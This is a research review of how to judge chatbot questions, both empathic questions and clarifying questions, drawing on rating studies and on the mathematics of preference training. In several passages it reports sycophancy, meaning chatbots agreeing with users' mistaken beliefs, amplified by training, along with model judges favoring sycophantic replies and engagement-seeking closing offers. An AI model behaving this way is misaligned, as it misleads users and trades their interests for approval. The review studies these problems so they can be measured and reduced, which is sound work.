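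In one disagreement, a reply asked a lonely person, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The crowdworker scored it as strong exploration, the highest possible mark. All three experts called it weak because it was superficial and left the person to find support elsewhere. This is one example with one crowdworker, but it is consistent with untrained raters giving credit for asking a question at all, while experts consider what the person is being asked to do.

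Expert ratings aren't necessarily the best standard, however. The people who told the recorded stories had rated how the replies made them feel. On the six items that could be compared, crowdworkers agreed with the storytellers better than experts did (a median of .33 against .11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers and storytellers were both being generous. None of these items concerned questions, so it remains open whether experts or crowdworkers better predict how a question feels to the person who receives it.

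In a study by Knob and colleagues, an expert gave the ChatGPT and Gemini conversations the highest marks for being friendly, nice and sensible, but the lowest for empathic listening, partly because they did so little to explore feelings. The ratings came from only one expert, who had also written the model conversations and knew that the others came from AI. The standard was also sometimes harsh, since one of the conversations judged was a pleasant chat about a thriller, in which the listener asked what the book was about.

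Laypeople may be especially likely to miss a reply that takes the user's side too readily. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay raters, by majority vote, caught only 60% of the replies that both clinically trained annotators had identified as endorsing the user's view of their situation. A question can also take the user's side too readily. In one conversation that Svikhnushina and colleagues classified, a speaker says that a friend is always using them, and the listener replies, "is she really your friend then?" That may feel supportive, but it encourages the speaker to give up on a friendship that the listener knows almost nothing about.

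### Checks before calling a question empathic

A rater who has read the whole conversation should check the following.

1. Has the user already expressed a feeling, and does the reply respond to it? If so, a question can follow. If the user hasn't made the feeling clear, the question may have to come first.
2. Is it really a question? "Have you tried talking to him?" is usually advice, and raters should judge it as advice.
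3. What is the answer for? It should help the chatbot to comfort or assist the user. The more painful or private the detail, the better the reason for asking has to be, and the user should be able to decline easily.
4. Does the question assume something about the user or about someone who isn't there to give their side?
5. What happened next? Look for signs that the user felt understood or pressured, and see whether the chatbot simply went back to its usual sequence. A calm factual answer isn't proof of relief.

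Existing criteria partly cover questions in emotional conversations. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) has a language model judge whether a chatbot validates before solving problems and encourages the user to explore their feelings, and consider whether its questions are open, inviting more than a yes or no. That last criterion needs care because it concerns the form of the question. The closed question "Do you want to talk about it?" would fit almost any bad news, so it doesn't show that the chatbot was listening. But for someone whose girlfriend cheated, it may be kinder than the open question "How did you find out?" because it lets them choose whether to talk.

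## Judging clarifying questions in practical tasks

Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a trip or explain a rash wants an answer, and a clarifying question makes them wait for it. The wait is worthwhile if the user then tells the chatbot something it needed and couldn't have guessed. To test this, researchers can use ratings, but they can also count how many useful results people find, or plant a mistake in a recommendation and see who catches it.

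### Good and bad questions in web search

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues gave 89 people web search tasks, such as gathering information for a vacation in Bellevue, Washington. Some used a plain search page. Others also saw clarifying questions with clickable answers above the results, and clicking an answer added it to their search.

Two experts wrote the questions in advance, and the researchers kept only those that the experts and a group of pilot users rated the same for quality. "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" counted as high quality because one of the answers was Bellevue in Washington. A mid-quality question was whether the user needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska. A low-quality question was what the user wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, which is no use for planning this trip.

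The table compares search sessions without questions with sessions that showed questions of only one quality.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Rated helpfulness as positive | Relevant results found | Seconds per relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.86 | 36 |
| Low quality only | 3.00 | 22% | 2.17 | 32 |
| Mid quality only | 3.63 | 50% | 1.58 | 35 |
| High quality only | 3.65 | 72% | 2.96 | 30 |

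People were most satisfied, and found the most, when the questions were good. They were less satisfied with bad questions than with none, which again suggests that people don't reward every question. But the paper marks none of these differences as statistically significant, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

Satisfaction also didn't follow search performance very closely. People who saw mid-quality questions were almost as satisfied as people who saw good ones, but found the fewest relevant results. People who saw bad questions were the least satisfied, although they found slightly more relevant results than people who saw no questions. Chance may explain some of this, but a developer who looked only at satisfaction would have concluded that mid-quality questions were nearly as good as the best ones.

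A good question did little to make up for an earlier bad one. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a high-quality question followed a low-quality one, and 2.97 where another low-quality question did. Zou and colleagues call this tiny difference an improvement, but both averages are below the 3.33 for sessions without questions.

*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reports another large experiment, in which high-quality questions improved both search performance and satisfaction. Low- and mid-quality questions did harm, and the researchers concluded that showing no question may be better than showing one of these.

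People will answer many questions if they see a reason to. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) reports an experiment with a system for finding products, in which users were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, but not many more. So users may put up with even unnecessary questions from a chatbot.

### Asking about symptoms

A person with a health problem often doesn't know which details matter. Doctors learn to ask for them, and researchers at Google tried to make a chatbot do the same. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which 163 people in total asked about their own health. In the first, 8 of 10 people preferred a chatbot that spent its first four turns only asking questions over one that answered immediately. One participant said the chatbot that asked questions felt more like talking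 to a doctor.

In the largest study, 130 people used two chatbots in random order without knowing which was which. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, which asked a clarifying question in 8.0% of its first replies. The other was a version of it that Google had adapted to ask about the user's circumstances, which asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies. When people compared the two directly, they preferred the adapted version for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its replies and how well it understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would choose for a future question.

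The result on relevance is not very informative, because a chatbot that hardly ever asks questions can't score well on the relevance of its questions. The two chatbots also had different layouts. The one that asked more questions showed its best answer so far in a column beside the conversation, so people could read it before answering the questions. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that their results combine the effects of the questions and the layout. They measured people's impressions, not whether the health information was more accurate.

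In an earlier study in the series, the chatbot gave long answers with clarifying questions in the middle or at the end. Only 1 of 10 people answered any of them directly. One person said, "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about."

Some people in that study preferred the chatbot that didn't ask. They generally said that their needs didn't have to be narrowed down and that its answers were already comprehensive. A chatbot can tell someone what a vaccine protects against without asking anything first, but it probably needs a description of their leg pain to identify the cause.

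### What the answers are worth

The health studies don't show how much of the benefit came from the users' answers. *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024) came closer to measuring this. Sixty-five people asked for a short document, such as an email to a friend they hadn't spoken to in 20 years, and answered three questions about it. They then saw two versions side by side, one based on the request and their answers and the other on the request alone. The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which are now old models.

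In 71 comparisons, people preferred the version that used their answers 41 times and the other version 25 times, with no preference in the remaining 5 (p = .028). Everyone had answered the questions before judging either document, so the experience of being asked can't easily explain why they preferred one to the other. However, the answers may not fully explain the preference either, because Tix also told the model to include "creative original insights" in the version that used them but not in the other.

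People could then ask for changes to either document. In the 36 cases where they did, 18 preferred the version that had used their answers and 13 preferred the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few cases, a real advantage might have gone undetected. But a question before a draft may matter less when the user can easily correct the draft afterwards.

In a final survey, 74% of people agreed that answering the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. A user can get this benefit even if the chatbot makes poor use of the answers. The survey also found that 64% felt the AI was "more engaged with my problem" because it had asked. This describes how people felt about being asked, and they could have said the same if both documents had been bad.

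### Two questions before a recommendation

A chatbot can use a user's answer to a clarifying question correctly and still get something else wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) tested whether clarifying questions affect how carefully people check for such mistakes. In the study, 180 people each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a pair of earbuds. The assistant asked half of them two questions before making its recommendation and gave the other half its recommendation straight away.

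Each decision had three parts, and the recommendation had to meet a requirement for each. In one scenario, people needed a smart lock installed on their door within a week. The assistant could ask whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. Either was acceptable as long as the lock was installed on time.

The researchers prepared all the recommendations in advance to control the mistakes. Every participant received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For example, a person who wanted to install the lock themselves might receive a plan that let them do so but missed the deadline because the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the mistake by comparing the recommendation with them.

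Participants either accepted the recommendation unchanged or chose parts to change and wrote what they would ask the assistant to do. At the end, the researchers showed participants the planted faults and asked whether they had noticed them.

| Measure | Two questions | No questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.9 |
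| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 55.0 seconds | 80.7 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 52% | 39% |
| Named the fault in a written request | 30% | 38% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 40% | 50% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the last two (p = .14 for naming the fault and p = .075 for noticing it). People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time on the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones.

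The shorter review may not mean that people were careless. The timer started when the recommendation arrived, so it excluded the time they spent answering questions. By then they had already thought about two of the three parts, so they may have read faster. They were also quicker when there was no error to find, spending 53.3 seconds on correct recommendations, compared with 75.5 seconds for the other group.

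Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct recommendations and by 13 for faulty ones. So the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, without much change in how well they told good ones from bad ones. Whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two thirds of the recommendations in the experiment were faulty, far more than most people would tolerate from a real product. If only 5 in 100 were faulty and people behaved the same way, they would accept about 14 more correct recommendations and fewer than one more faulty one. That would be worthwhile for people choosing earbuds, but perhaps not for people choosing the dose of a medicine.

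People who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of those with a fault in a part it hadn't asked about (p = .019). They also named the fault less often when it was in a part the assistant had asked about (23% against 37%). When the researchers later asked whether they had noticed the fault, they said they had in 37% and 43% of cases respectively, which is not a significant difference.

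People who answered the assistant's questions and people who were asked none gave similar ratings on all three statements about trust in the assistant. Yet 81% of those who answered questions agreed at least somewhat that the questions made them trust the final response more. Asking users whether questions increased their trust is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their trust ratings with those of users who were asked none.

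The null results on naming and noticing faults are harder to interpret. Both differences point toward less scrutiny after questions, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. It showed that people accepted more faulty recommendations after answering questions, but not that they overlooked more faults. People knowingly accepted some faults, leaving unchanged 24% of the faulty parts they said they had noticed.

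### Being asked and getting what you asked for

The people who answered questions also received better recommendations, so the study can't show that being asked made them feel understood and less guarded.

Each question had two possible answers, and the recommendation followed the one the person chose. For parts the assistant hadn't asked about, the researchers picked an option at random, which would match the person's preference about half the time. On average, people who answered two questions got what they preferred in about 2.5 of the three parts, and people who answered none got it in about 1.5. The difference showed in what they wrote, where people asked for a change because of a personal preference in 11% of cases after questions and 19% without them.

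Their higher satisfaction was therefore partly justified. Someone who would rather install their own lock has good reason to be pleased when the assistant recommends one they can install. These people also had reason to feel understood, since the assistant had more information about them and used it. Some of the gain may still have come from the questions themselves, but these results don't show how much.

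The same problem affects the comparison between faults. When a fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, that part always used the option the person had chosen. A faulty part elsewhere used an option they might not have wanted, which gave them another reason to reject it or at least look more closely.

The researchers suspect that both explanations are partly right. They suggest that answering a question and seeing the answer reflected in the recommendation makes that part of the decision feel settled, much as grounding does between people. They think a better fit alone may not explain why people felt less need to double-check or thought they had fewer criteria to keep track of. This is reasonable but not decisive, because a recommendation that suits you in two respects might well lead you to assume that the rest is fine. An experiment in which researchers asked everyone questions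 but ignored the answers of a random half would help separate the explanations.

The experiment also had no real consequences for participants, since nobody had to use the lock. People spending their own money might check more carefully, whether or not the assistant asks questions. On the other hand, broken requirements are among the easier mistakes to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, and only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources.

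### When a question is needed

A chatbot should ask a clarifying question if the answer would probably improve its response enough to justify the interruption. Zhang and Choi, in *Clarify When Necessary*, say that this depends partly on whether the request has one dominant interpretation and partly on whether the user values speed over care. Most people who ask for the weather in Paris mean the capital of France, so a chatbot can answer and mention its assumption. If the user is booking a flight and lives near Paris, Texas, the chatbot should ask.

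A chatbot can also guess a user's preferences from those of similar people. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to weigh the burden of answering questions against how well the result represents the user's preferences. Guessing saves effort because people who share some preferences tend to share others, but the guesses can be systematically biased, and asking can reduce that bias. An evaluator who looks only at average ratings could miss this benefit. For instance, if a travel assistant assumes that everyone wants the cheapest flight, most users may be happy, but someone who can't manage a change of planes may get a flight that requires one.

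An ambiguous phrase isn't always a reason to ask. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied conversations in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. The builders hardly ever asked about ambiguous words such as "that". They asked when they were unsure about the task, for instance whether to repeat a pattern, or they built something and then asked, "like this?" Language models asked more about ambiguous words and less about the task.

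The models' caution would sometimes have helped. One builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", started building and later had to make extensive changes. A model that received the same instruction asked whether it should mirror the blocks. Still, misplacing a few blocks in a game does little harm, and acting first can be a sensible way to find out what someone wants, though it makes less sense when the action is sending an email to 400 customers.

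The best way to test whether a detail was needed is to compare results with and without it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, did this with AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. They removed a detail from the instructions and supplied it at a set point in the task, without the agent having to ask. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. No user rated the conversation, so the results show how much the information helped, not how it felt to be asked.

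On one set of tasks, agents solved 80% when they knew from the start exactly what they were supposed to produce, and 40% when they never found out. They solved 78% when they found out a tenth of the way through, but only 50% when they found out 30% of the way through and 39% when they found out 70% of the way through. By then, they had apparently done too much work on the wrong assumption. Details about which data to use remained helpful for longer, but agents that got them very late did worse than agents that never got them (25% against 33%). Some of these figures come from only a handful of tasks, so the general pattern is more reliable than any one percentage.

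On the same set of tasks, the agents solved 12% whether or not their instructions included the rules. A question about those rules might have looked sensible in the transcript, but the answer wouldn't have helped. On a set of programming tasks, by contrast, agents solved 81% with the rules and 56% without them. So an evaluator can't tell from a question's wording alone whether it is needed.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide for themselves when to ask. Every task had something missing, though not always something essential. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first two typically asked their first question around halfway through, too late to help much if they had misunderstood the goal. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the result shows why an evaluator should record when a chatbot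 asks as well as whether it does.

A developer can run the same kind of check on a chatbot by adding the missing detail to some requests. If the detail doesn't improve the replies, the chatbot didn't need to ask for it. If it improves them a lot, the chatbot should have asked, and a version that didn't should get a lower score even if users liked its speed.

### Whether the answer changed the reply

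An evaluator can test whether the chatbot used the user's answer to a clarifying question by running the conversation again with a different answer. If the user now wants someone else to install the lock, the recommendation should include an installer. Language models can give different replies to identical messages, so the evaluator should run each version several times before attributing a change in the recommendation to the user's answer.

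The user's answer should change the part of the reply it affects, and the rest should still meet the user's requirements. A coder who checked only whether the assistant had used the answer would approve the recommendation with the two-week mounting bracket, because it let the person install the lock themselves. The coder also has to check the deadline in the original request.

Some questions are worth asking even if the user's answer doesn't change the chatbot's reply. If a chatbot asks about allergies before suggesting a recipe and the user has none, it may suggest the recipe it would have suggested anyway. Before deciding that the question was pointless, the evaluator should try answers that ought to change the suggestion, such as a peanut allergy.

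### Whether the user still checked the result

To find out whether questions make users less careful, the evaluator needs both correct recommendations and ones with known faults. If all of them were correct, a higher acceptance rate would look like a pure improvement, and if all were faulty, the evaluator couldn't tell whether users had become better at spotting faults or just more suspicious. Some faults should be in the parts the chatbot asked about, because people in the smart lock experiment were most likely to accept faults there.

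Other features can also affect whether users check a chatbot's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources made them rely less on wrong answers. Both explanations and links made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. If a new version of a chatbot asks more questions and also gives more explanations, either change could be why users accept more of its mistakes.

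In the smart lock experiment, people could find the fault only by comparing the plan with their own deadline. Links wouldn't have exposed it, because the assistant reported its sources accurately and the bracket did take two weeks to arrive. A chatbot could make the comparison easier by listing each requirement beside the part of its recommendation that meets it. The researchers suggest showing users which requirements the assistant has checked, and having it take extra care with the parts it has asked about. They didn't test either idea, and a list that wrongly marked the deadline as met could make the problem worse.

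## Choosing raters and training on what they prefer

A rater who sees only a clarifying question can't tell how much the user's answer will help, so raters can reject a question when comparing single replies but prefer it when comparing whole exchanges. The choice of raters also affects how chatbots behave, because developers train them on people's choices between replies, and a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot.

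### Rating one reply or the whole exchange

In at least one widely used collection of such choices, raters tended to prefer direct advice to clarifying questions. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analyzed seven collections. They used a small neural network to find how paired replies tended to differ, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how it related to the raters' choices after adjusting for length. In HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, replies that gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions had a win rate 7 percentage points higher. This is a correlation, so the direct replies may have won for other reasons. But Movva and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on these choices may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even though the raters only wanted help where it was possible.

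In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that the usual rating procedure teaches chatbots to guess what users mean instead of asking. Raters see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next reply, so they may prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a clarifying question. The researchers propose having the rater answer the clarifying question, read the chatbot's next reply, and then judge whether the exchange produced the right answer.

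Suppose four people ask how long a football match lasts, and three mean soccer while one means American football. A direct answer of 90 minutes satisfies three of the four, so it scores 0.75. If the chatbot asks which sport they mean and then answers each person correctly, the question scores 1. If it asks whether they mean professional or amateur football and then tells everyone 90 minutes, the question scores 0.75, the same as the direct answer. Ties go to the direct answer because it takes less of the user's time.

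Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this scoring with simulated users. They took search questions for which annotators had supplied one or more answers, assigned each answer to a separate simulated user, and had a language model write that user's response to the clarifying question. They then trained three small models to ask better questions. One version learned from an existing preference model built on 3.8 million judgments of single replies, and another from whether the later answers were right. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. A system scores 100 when it gives every expected answer and no others.

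| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on single-reply preferences helped Llama 2 a little and made almost no difference to the other two models. Training on later answers improved all three by 5 to 7 points. The versions that could choose whether to ask a question asked in 56% to 61% of cases. They scored better than answering directly but much worse than always asking. Their choices of when to ask also helped little. Llama 2 scored 24.3, and would have scored 23.4 if it had asked equally often but at random.

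These results show that later answers are a better guide than single-reply preferences to which clarifying question to ask. The single-reply preference model only ranked questions against each other, so the results don't show that raters of single replies prefer direct answers. The correlation in HH-RLHF comes closer to testing that idea.

Another weakness is that the language model playing the simulated users knew the answer each user was supposed to want. The researchers threw out responses that stated it, but hints could have slipped through. Such hints might explain why asking helped even with questions that had only one answer, where Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this rise as a sign that clarifying questions help more generally. Real users may also find a question tiresome, and the score accounts for that only in a tie.

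Rating the whole exchange lets raters see the benefit they are supposed to be judging, but people who have answered a chatbot's questions may check its recommendation less carefully.

### Who the raters are

Huang and colleagues found that people who asked more questions were liked more by their conversation partners, but not by people who read the transcripts. Clarifying questions may also appeal more to the person who wrote the request than to an observer, because only the writer knows what they meant. If someone asks how long a football game lasts and means American football, an observer who assumes they mean soccer will see nothing wrong with the answer "90 minutes".

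But letting people judge replies to their own requests may worsen sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reasoning that someone with a mistaken belief will favor the reply that shares it. They didn't test this. If they are right, an evaluator may want the user to judge whether the chatbot understood the request and someone else to judge whether the answer is correct.

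Raters recruited in different places can also want opposite things. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users and visitors to LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots, were more likely to prefer a reply if it contained flippant jokes, while raters in HH-RLHF were less likely to. They caution that when developers mix collections for training, conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the chatbot unpredictably. The 7-point preference for direct advice comes from one collection, so a developer's own users may not share it. The same rater may also choose differently at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for shifts in preference that depend on the rater's state when choosing.

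### How a small preference grows in training

A preference model gives each reply a score, which developers call its reward. The most common way to connect these scores to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that a reply wins depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each reply wins half the time. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Training adjusts the preference model's rewards until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

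If two replies are identical except that one ends with a question, and raters pick that one 55% of the time, the formula implies a reward difference of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies with high rewards, while keeping it fairly close to its original behavior. Shapira and colleagues use the standard result for an idealized version of this step. A reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly the training favors high rewards. The odds that a reply contains a question are therefore multiplied by e^(0.20β).

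If the chatbot originally asked a question in 20% of its replies, the odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. With β at 5, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 to 0.68, and the question rate rises to 41%. The next table gives the results for other values of β, and for raters who choose the reply *without* a question 55% of the time.

| Strength of training (β) | Question rate if raters slightly favor questions | Question rate if raters slightly disfavor them |
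|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |

Within each column, the raters' mild preference stays the same and only the strength of the training changes. The raters also compared only two replies at a time. Someone who would enjoy an occasional question but hate constant ones may still choose the reply with a question every time, so these choices don't show how many questions are too many.

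Combining raters' choices can strengthen the preference before training starts. Developers often have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice, as *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes. If each of five raters independently has a 55% chance of choosing the question, the majority chooses it 59% of the time. The difference in reward rises from 0.20 to 0.38, and with β at 5 the question rate reaches 62% instead of 41%.

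Real training follows this account only approximately, because the preference model learns from limited data, the optimization is inexact, and other features of the replies also affect the rewards. With strong training, a few replies with exceptionally high rewards can even reverse the direction of the change in the question rate. The starting rate also matters because training multiplies it, so a chatbot that never asks questions would not begin to ask them.

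Shapira and colleagues tested the argument on sycophancy rather than questions. They wrote prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and found that public preference models gave agreeing replies a higher average reward than correcting ones on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, the chatbot agreed more on the prompts where agreeing had the higher average reward, and less on the others. The mathematics applies to any feature of a reply, so there is good reason to expect this selection to make questions more common if raters consistently favor them, and less common if raters consistently disfavor them.

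They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its original rate. In the example with questions, the penalty would be 0.20. But while agreeing with a false belief is always a fault, a question is sometimes what the user needs, so a flat penalty on questions would reduce the useful ones too.

### Grounding after preference training

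Experiments with language models suggest that preference training has tended to discourage them from asking questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations between people, split evenly among emotional support, teaching and persuasion. Wherever the supporter, teacher or persuader spoke, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. They then compared how often people and GPT-3.5 used three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and simple acknowledgments such as "I see."

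GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. People asked clarifying questions in 3.1% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. In teaching, though, people and GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about equally often (12.0% and 11.6%).

To find the cause, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested 10 versions saved during each stage. Training on example conversations made no clear difference. During preference training, the model's timing of each grounding act matched people's less and less. Its follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, but acknowledgments became more common and clarifying questions stayed below 1% throughout. In a separate set of models trained on human feedback, grounding acts became 7% to 12% less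 frequent on average, depending on the training method.

The preference data for Mistral suggest a reason. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. A language model chose between the replies, so the figures reflect its preferences rather than people's. The search also counted any question, whatever its purpose.

Telling a chatbot to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. With instructions to clarify and follow up, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its emotional support messages, about 1.5 times as often as people did. Its agreement with people about when to ask improved but remained low.

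*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of real conversations with chatbots, reports that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up. These ratios need some care because they compare chatbots with their own users. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and chatbots in 2%, but in a collection where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns. The study also counts requests such as "Can you make it longer?" as follow-ups, and users make these far more often than assistants do.

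Their other results are better evidence of a problem. Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with people. The human assistants had different tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the results fit the idea that chatbots guess and leave the user to correct them.

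The researchers also assembled 1,740 real requests and used a program to predict which ones needed a question. Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded in the desired way to 96% of the requests that needed no question but only 2% of the others, for an overall average of 23%. A small Llama model reached 54% when given the program's prediction of whether to clarify, follow up or just answer. This suggests that even a small model can often ask a question when told to, but can't reliably judge when one is needed.

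### What preference models and model judges reward

A model that replaces human raters may score replies with questions higher or lower than people would. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) presents a good method for detecting such discrepancies. It tests length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, but not questions.

For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite a reply to contain more of it, for instance by adding jargon. They then had the model rewrite that version to remove the jargon. They compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original reply, so that any other traces of rewriting would be in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers checked how often preference models and model judges matched the human majority.

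The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Model judges chose the more sycophantic reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two replies contained jargon, people had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in the worked example. But preference models trained on that data disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. The jargon in the training data may have come with other qualities that people liked, and the models apparently learned to reward the jargon itself.

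Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the disagreement to 32.5% by training the preference models on extra pairs in which the reply with the exaggerated feature lost. The same method could show whether a model judge scores a reply higher just because a question was added. It couldn't show whether the user's answer would have been useful, because the comparison ends before the user answers.

More recently, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested LLM judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

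Some direct evidence suggests that clarifying questions lower ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took requests that left out something important and had a model score replies from 1 to 10. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, and replies that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48. That preference may be reasonable, since a reply that covers both soccer and American football answers everyone without making them wait. But this works only when the possible meanings are few, and no reply can cover every résumé that "write me a résumé" might mean.

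The researchers also looked at WildBench, a test in which a model judges replies to real requests. Among its 50 most divisive requests, they found six underspecified ones where a chatbot had asked for clarification instead of answering. The reply that asked for clarification lost five of the six comparisons. This is a tiny sample, but a developer who uses a similar judge to choose between versions of a chatbot could discard the one that asks when it should.

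### Users who want different amounts of clarification

A 55% preference for questions can mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that 55% of people strongly want questions and 45% strongly don't. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same difference in reward, 0.20, in both cases. A single chatbot trained on that reward might suit the first group of users well enough and annoy nearly half of the second.

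Disagreement is common in preference data, and much of it seems to reflect taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in another. In samples of these pairs, about a fifth involved a request that left the task open, and each reply answered a reasonable version of it. Differences over how long or detailed a reply should be were even more common. In the first collection, their model judge picked a winner about as often when raters were divided (74% of pairs) as when they clearly agreed (73%).

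They also trained preference models to predict a spread of opinions instead of one score. These models still made many mistakes, but they identified divisive pairs better than the usual models, which did no better than guessing.

*LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds differences of this kind into a test. It has 50 simulated users, each with a detailed personality and nine conversational preferences, including one about clarification. A chatbot talks to each user over 10 sessions of five turns and has to work out from the conversation alone what that user likes. After every turn, the simulated user rates the reply on seven qualities, including emotional fit, length and humor.

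None of the seven scores measures whether the chatbot asked the right number of questions for that user, so the results don't show whether chatbots can adapt their questions. They do show that a chatbot can remember more about users and still suit them less well. DeepSeek R1 scored 28% higher on likability than Qwen3, although Qwen3 remembered more facts and got more of them right. Similarly, a chatbot might remember that a user dislikes questions and keep asking them.

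People who use the same words may not need the same clarifying questions. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, study descriptions such as "originality", which one reader of an essay may take to mean new ideas and another an unusual style. They found that people broadly agree on which descriptions are more open to interpretation. But they also point out that a description that is ambiguous to one user may be clear to another, and that users sometimes discover what they meant only after seeing their description applied. Asking everyone the same questions would waste some people's time, and others wouldn't have an answer yet.

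Evaluators should therefore look at the spread of ratings as well as the average. If a version that asks more questions wins 55% of comparisons, they can check whether the same people choose it every time. If so, letting users set how much the chatbot asks may be better than using one rate for everyone.

### Closing offers

A closing offer has an advantage over a clarifying question when people rate single replies. The offer adds a friendly ending without delaying the answer, and the rater never has to take part in the extra turn it invites. Single-reply ratings could therefore push a chatbot toward asking "Would you like me to turn this into a checklist?" and away from asking what the list is for. This is a prediction from how the ratings work, and testing it would require comparing ratings of the same replies with and without the offer.

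Critics can reasonably call these offers engagement-seeking, because an offer invites another turn whether or not the user needs one. *EUDAIMONIA* counts some closing lines as uncalled-for. If raters slightly favor replies with an offer, training can turn the offer into a habit without anyone intending it. Shapira and colleagues cite public reports that attribute unwanted changes in deployed chatbots to training that gave too much weight to short-term preferences.

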